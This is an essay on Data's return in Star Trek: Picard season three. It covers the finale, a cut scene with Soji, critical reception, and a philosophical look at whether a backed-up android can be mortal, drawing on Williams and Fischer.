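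The epilogue shows Data in counselling but is vague about what he does next. By contrast, Crusher becomes an admiral, Jack joins Starfleet, Worf gives lectures, and Seven of Nine, the Titan's first officer, gets command of the ship, renamed the Enterprise-G. When Fandom asked whether Data had a role in Starfleet, Matalas said he had ideas about Data "still being part of the final frontier" but wouldn't discuss them in case they were needed.

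### The scene with Soji

Matalas told Daily Star Trek News that the first draft of the finale included a scene between Data and Soji, but the production couldn't afford it. Soji, a major character in *Picard*'s first season, is an android whom Maddox created from one of Data's neurons, which makes her something like his daughter. Matalas also had to drop planned appearances by several characters from the older shows, and he counts these among his regrets.

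This loss matters more than most of the others because the season is about parents and children, and Picard and La Forge both end it reunited with their children. Data has already lost one daughter, Lal, whose remains went into his new body. Another daughter, Soji, is alive, but he has never met her. DeCandido's long list of missing characters in *All Good Things…* includes Riker's daughter, Picard's girlfriend and the Cardassians, but not Soji.

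Without Soji, Data also ends the story with no other android to talk to. Picard has an artificial body, but he was born human. Picard had warned the court about a race of Datas, and Soji comes from the first season's attempt to make more of them. Matalas hasn't described what she and Data would have said. The scene may have been no more than a hug, but even that would have reminded viewers that Data's standing affects other people.

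### Reviews and afterlife

Critics who had wanted a reunion generally liked the finale more. TrekMovie called it one of the most emotional and satisfying episodes of *Star Trek*. Den of Geek gave it five stars and singled out La Forge's wonder at Data's embrace of his emotions, but warned that anyone who disliked the season's fan service would probably dislike the finale too. Musings of a Middle Aged Geek disliked both, and dismissed the episode as "little more than a reunion tour". DeCandido compared the season to a meringue, tasty but insubstantial, though he loved the counselling scene and called Spiner's mixture of Data, Lore and Soong "absolutely glorious".

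Both sides have a point about Data. The flight is exciting, but reviewers immediately compared it to *Star Wars*, and its emotional force depends on a conversation from 1990. The counselling scene was much cheaper to make and gives him something new to do. Matalas admitted to Daily Star Trek News that the season hadn't had much time "to talk about feelings". Trekking with Dennis' *The weirdly contradictory nature of Star Trek* complains more broadly that the season's writers wouldn't stick to what the show had already established. Data's supposedly new feelings and Soji's absence both support that complaint.

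As of early December 2026, no film or series appears to have continued this Data's story. Matalas hoped to make a spin-off called *Star Trek: Legacy*, about Seven's crew, with the older characters making occasional appearances. When he described it to TV Guide in 2023, he named Riker, Crusher, Worf, La Forge, Troi and Picard, but not Data. Paramount rejected the pitch, according to an August 2026 CinemaBlend report. In September 2026, Matalas said he would still love to make a follow-up.

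Data seems unlikely to return soon. Cheng (2026) reported in *How 'Star Trek' Fell From Streaming Anchor to Stuck in Limbo* that Paramount was favouring films over streaming series. Joest (2026) wrote in *Skydance Canceled All The Star Trek Shows* that Spiner had heard "whispers" of one cancelled show returning, apparently the animated comedy *Lower Decks*. But that series is set about twenty years before the merged android wakes up.

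## In what sense is Data now mortal?

Data died twice, and he asked for the second death. In "Et in Arcadia Ego, Part 2", the finale of *Picard*'s first season, Picard dies protecting a colony of androids, and his mind wakes in a computer simulation. There he meets Data, whom he has mourned for twenty years. Picard tells Data that he loved him. Picard also learns that a new body is waiting for him. Before he leaves, Data asks Picard to switch him off after returning to the real world.

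In an exchange that CBR quotes, Picard asks Data whether he wants to die. "Not exactly, sir," Data says. He wants "to live, however briefly, knowing my life is finite." He believes that mortality gives human life its meaning, that peace, love and friendship are "precious because we know they cannot endure," and that "a butterfly that lives forever is really not a butterfly at all."

His reasoning seems to go like this:

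1. Human lives are finite, and humans know it.
2. This knowledge gives their lives meaning, because it makes peace, love and friendship precious.
3. Data wants a life with that kind of meaning.
4. In the simulation, his life need never end.
5. So someone must end it.

The last step is hasty, because being mortal doesn't require dying immediately. Data could have asked for a limited lifespan, as Picard received. According to StarTrek.com's *RECAP* of the episode, the scientist Agnes Jurati programmed Picard's new body to last as long as he would have lived without his brain disease. There was only one spare body, though, which Altan Soong had meant for himself, and it went to Picard.

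The simulation gives Data a very short old age. He lies on a couch in a dressing gown while "Blue Skies", the song from Riker's wedding, plays in the real world. He holds the hand of a younger Picard, grows old and dies.

Miller, in *How 'Star Trek: Picard' Paid off Data's 'Next Generation' Storylines*, offers another explanation for the request, which is that this Data can't remember dying in *Nemesis* and so doesn't know what the last experience of a human life is like. That would explain why he wants to die now, but it fits poorly with his own answer, which is about living with the knowledge of death.

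### Does a life need an end?

Data's view has support from the philosopher Bernard Williams, whose essay "The Makropulos Case" (1973) uses an example from a play by Karel Čapek. In the play, Elina Makropulos has drunk an elixir of life and stayed 42 for three hundred years. Everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, so she refuses another dose and dies.

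Williams thinks people have reason to go on living because of categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a novel. Hunger doesn't give a man this kind of reason, because he wants food only if he is going to be alive. Williams argues that someone who lived forever with the same character would eventually run out of categorical desires. If her character changed enough for her to find new ones, it's unclear whether the later life would give her what she had wanted from survival.

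Williams therefore agrees with Data that an endless life would lose its meaning, but he thinks so because it would become boring. He doesn't claim that love needs to end. He also considers death a misfortune for anyone who still has categorical desires. By his reasoning, Data should die when he has nothing left to live for, but the simulated Data never complains of that. Data's strongest desire, to have lived a finite life, is odd because he can fulfill it only by dying.

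John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). Fischer accepts that some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can do it may have no wish to climb it again. But people can keep returning to good food, music and sex without tiring of them, if they leave suitable gaps. He argues that a sensible mix of these pleasures could keep an endless life worth living, even if it had dull stretches, as ordinary lives do. Fischer also sees no reason why an immortal's character couldn't develop over time, as a mortal's does.

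Fischer's case is even stronger for Data than for most humans. Data was happy to play poker with the same people for years, and if anyone could enjoy it for ten thousand years, he probably could. /Film's article about Spiner's performance says that even after seven years Data approached humanity "with a fresh face every day".

The second premise of Data's argument is the weakest. If La Forge became immortal tomorrow, his friendship with Data wouldn't be worth any less, though knowing that time is short may well make people pay more attention to their friends. Even if Data were immortal, his friendships would still end when his friends died.

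The butterfly comparison is a separate and better argument. A butterfly that lived forever might have a wonderful time, but it would be a different sort of creature. Humans die, so an android who wants to be like them should want to die too, whether or not death gives life meaning. This is in character for Data, who told Riker when they first met that he would give up his superiority to be human. The argument also requires less of any new body, which would only have to give him a life reasonably like a human one.

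### A body that grows old

Season three clearly gives Data a body that ages, but it is much less clear that the body will die, or that nobody could restore his mind afterwards.

In his recorded log, Altan Soong says he has given the new android "the wisdom and true human aesthetic of age", a line quoted in /Film's *In Star Trek*. TrekNews's *Star Trek* review calls this a "realistic aging algorithm". When Data wakes up after the contest with Lore, he tilts his head in his usual way and his neck cracks. This delights him, because he has always wanted to know the whole of human experience and has never had a bad neck before. Jammer's Reviews' *Star Trek* page on "Surrender" suggests that Data's experience of ageing could have filled an episode of its own, which would have been a better use of the time than the hostage scenes.

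Data's ageing also solved a problem for Spiner. After season one, he told TV Guide that there was only "a finite amount of time" in which he could play Data. According to Den of Geek's article on the interview, he complained that people had told him he wasn't too old for the part, and then that he was. The effects team had digitally made him look younger in season one, but an old Data could look Spiner's age.

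However, an android can look old without being any closer to death. In "Inheritance", the 1993 episode about Soong's android wife Juliana, La Forge mentions that she ages in appearance "like Data". The line explained why Spiner's face had changed over seven years. So the original Data was already ageing outwardly, though he should still have outlived his friends by centuries. Soong's word "aesthetic" seems to describe the same outward ageing. Data's cracking neck is better evidence that he is mortal, since a programme that only changed his looks would not need to make his neck crack.

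Noonian Soong programmed Juliana to die, and Jurati gave Picard's body a lifespan. StarTrek.com's recaps of "The Bounty" and "Surrender" mention no similar arrangement for Data. Jurati apparently had to add Picard's lifespan deliberately, so a golem may not die of old age unless its maker designs it to. Altan Soong presumably meant Data to die, since he gave the body human frailties such as a stiff neck, but he died before finishing the work and may not have set a lifespan.

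Data's new body might be repairable if it wears out. In an interview quoted in /Film's *Star Trek's Brent Spiner Swore Off Playing Data*, Spiner stresses that Data "still has an artificial body". The same article describes it as organs and tissue where the old one was metal, so repairs may be harder than they used to be. Still, La Forge has just spent two decades restoring a crashed starship, and he could presumably repair parts of Data's body.

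### The promise Picard made

The writers knew that Data's return was hard to reconcile with his last request. When the old crew gather around the Titan's conference table in "Surrender", Picard recalls his promise to let Data experience death. He says they are all glad to see Data, but he hopes they haven't betrayed that promise. Data answers that the version of him who made the request is "resting peacefully", and that the present version "would rather be no place else in the universe" (*RECAP*).

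This is a good answer if the merged android comes from the backup in B-4. In that case he never made the request, so he hasn't changed his mind about it. Picard kept his promise to the Data who made the request.

/Film's *In Star Trek* takes a harsher view of Soong, arguing that he clearly didn't let Data's consciousness be deleted and wasn't concerned with Data's pleas to die. Secretly keeping a copy of the simulated Data would be a serious betrayal. But it would also mean that Data is wrong about his other self resting peacefully, and the official recap of the season-one finale treats the simulated Data's shutdown as a real death.

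Soong still bears some of the blame. According to CBR, he attended the small service Picard held when he switched Data off. Soong knew Data had wanted to die, yet he later put much of him into another android. The Data in the backup had asked neither to die nor to be put into that android.

For some viewers, Data's return undoes his death, whatever the technical basis. Trekking with Dennis' *Five Changes I'd Have Made To Star Trek* would have left Data dead after season one. The Doux Reviews (2023) reviewer at first feared that bringing him back would make his upsetting death "a cheat", but accepted the return because the android combined several characters and was "not really Data". That reading preserves Data's death, but if the android isn't really Data, the crew haven't been reunited with their friend.

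It seems better to call the simulated Data's death real because something was lost in it. If the merged android comes from the older backup, he has the same personality and nearly all the same memories, but he doesn't remember the study, the fire or Picard saying that he loved him. His answer at the conference table shows that he knows about the request, but someone could have told him. Picard may be the only person alive who remembers the conversation that let him stop grieving.

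### Has Data ever died?

Shortly before the conversation at the table, Data says that he has "already tasted death". This is hard to reconcile with his answer to Picard. If the Data who died is someone else, resting peacefully, it isn't obvious which death this Data has tasted, since the backup in B-4 predates both earlier deaths.

The writers were probably thinking of *Nemesis* or the simulation, and Data is loosely counting an earlier version's death as his own. A neater but less likely explanation is that he means the contest with Lore, which ended only minutes earlier. Data would remember fading away completely in that contest, after which La Forge told the others that he was gone.

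Other characters talk about death just as loosely. In "The Bounty", Jack asks Picard how he survived his brain disease, and Picard replies that he didn't, which is why he has an artificial body (*RECAP*). Picard means that he died, even though he is still there to talk to his son. When he says he has watched Data die twice, La Forge corrects him, saying that those were Data the android and this is Data the something else. La Forge is more careful than Picard or Data, but he stops being careful as soon as he has his friend back.

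Spiner disagrees with all of them. He thinks Data never died, and compares Data's memories to a rescued hard drive. "Well, we tried to off Data," he joked to Britt. Britt compares Data to Sherlock Holmes, whom Arthur Conan Doyle killed off and then had to revive because readers wanted him back. The comparison suits Data, who loves playing Holmes, but Holmes turned out to have survived and didn't need to be restored from a copy.

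On Spiner's view, Picard has no reason to feel guilty about Data's return, but he didn't grant Data's wish either, because switching off the simulation couldn't kill Data while the backup survived. On this view, everyone at the service was mourning someone who was still in storage. By contrast, *It's always life or death!* (2023), a review of "The Bounty", says Data went "from mostly dead to all dead" in the season-one finale. The joke fits the way his death scene plays much better than Spiner's theory does.

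The hard-drive comparison also leaves out the age of the backup, which determines how much a restored computer loses. The same should go for Data. If he lost only his last few days, the loss would be more like amnesia than death, and Spiner would be nearly right about *Nemesis*. Restoring the merged android from B-4's files would be much worse, because the resulting Data would have none of Lore in him, would never have cried over an ensign feeding his cat, and would not know that his friends had grown old.

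### Can someone with a backup be mortal?

If being mortal means that nobody could ever bring him back, the simulated Data didn't gain the mortality he wanted by choosing to be switched off. A backup already existed, and season three shows that someone could use it to bring him back.

Data wanted to live knowing that his life was finite. That requires only that his particular life can end, even if someone later starts another from an old copy. The simulated Data's life did end, and the merged android's will too if his body eventually fails and nobody has made a newer copy. Picard is in a similar position. Jurati and Soong moved his mind into a new body once, and someone could presumably do it again, but nobody concludes that he is immortal.

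Data can't be sure his death will be final. People have twice run a version of him without asking, first in the simulation and then in Soong's android, and Starfleet put the second one to work in a vault. An ageing body won't stop another admirer with access to his files from running a copy. Human patients can refuse resuscitation in advance, and Data could leave similar instructions. Picard's promise in season one worked a little like that, but it covered only the Data he was speaking to. If the new Data wants a finite life, he will have to ask for another promise that also covers any copies.
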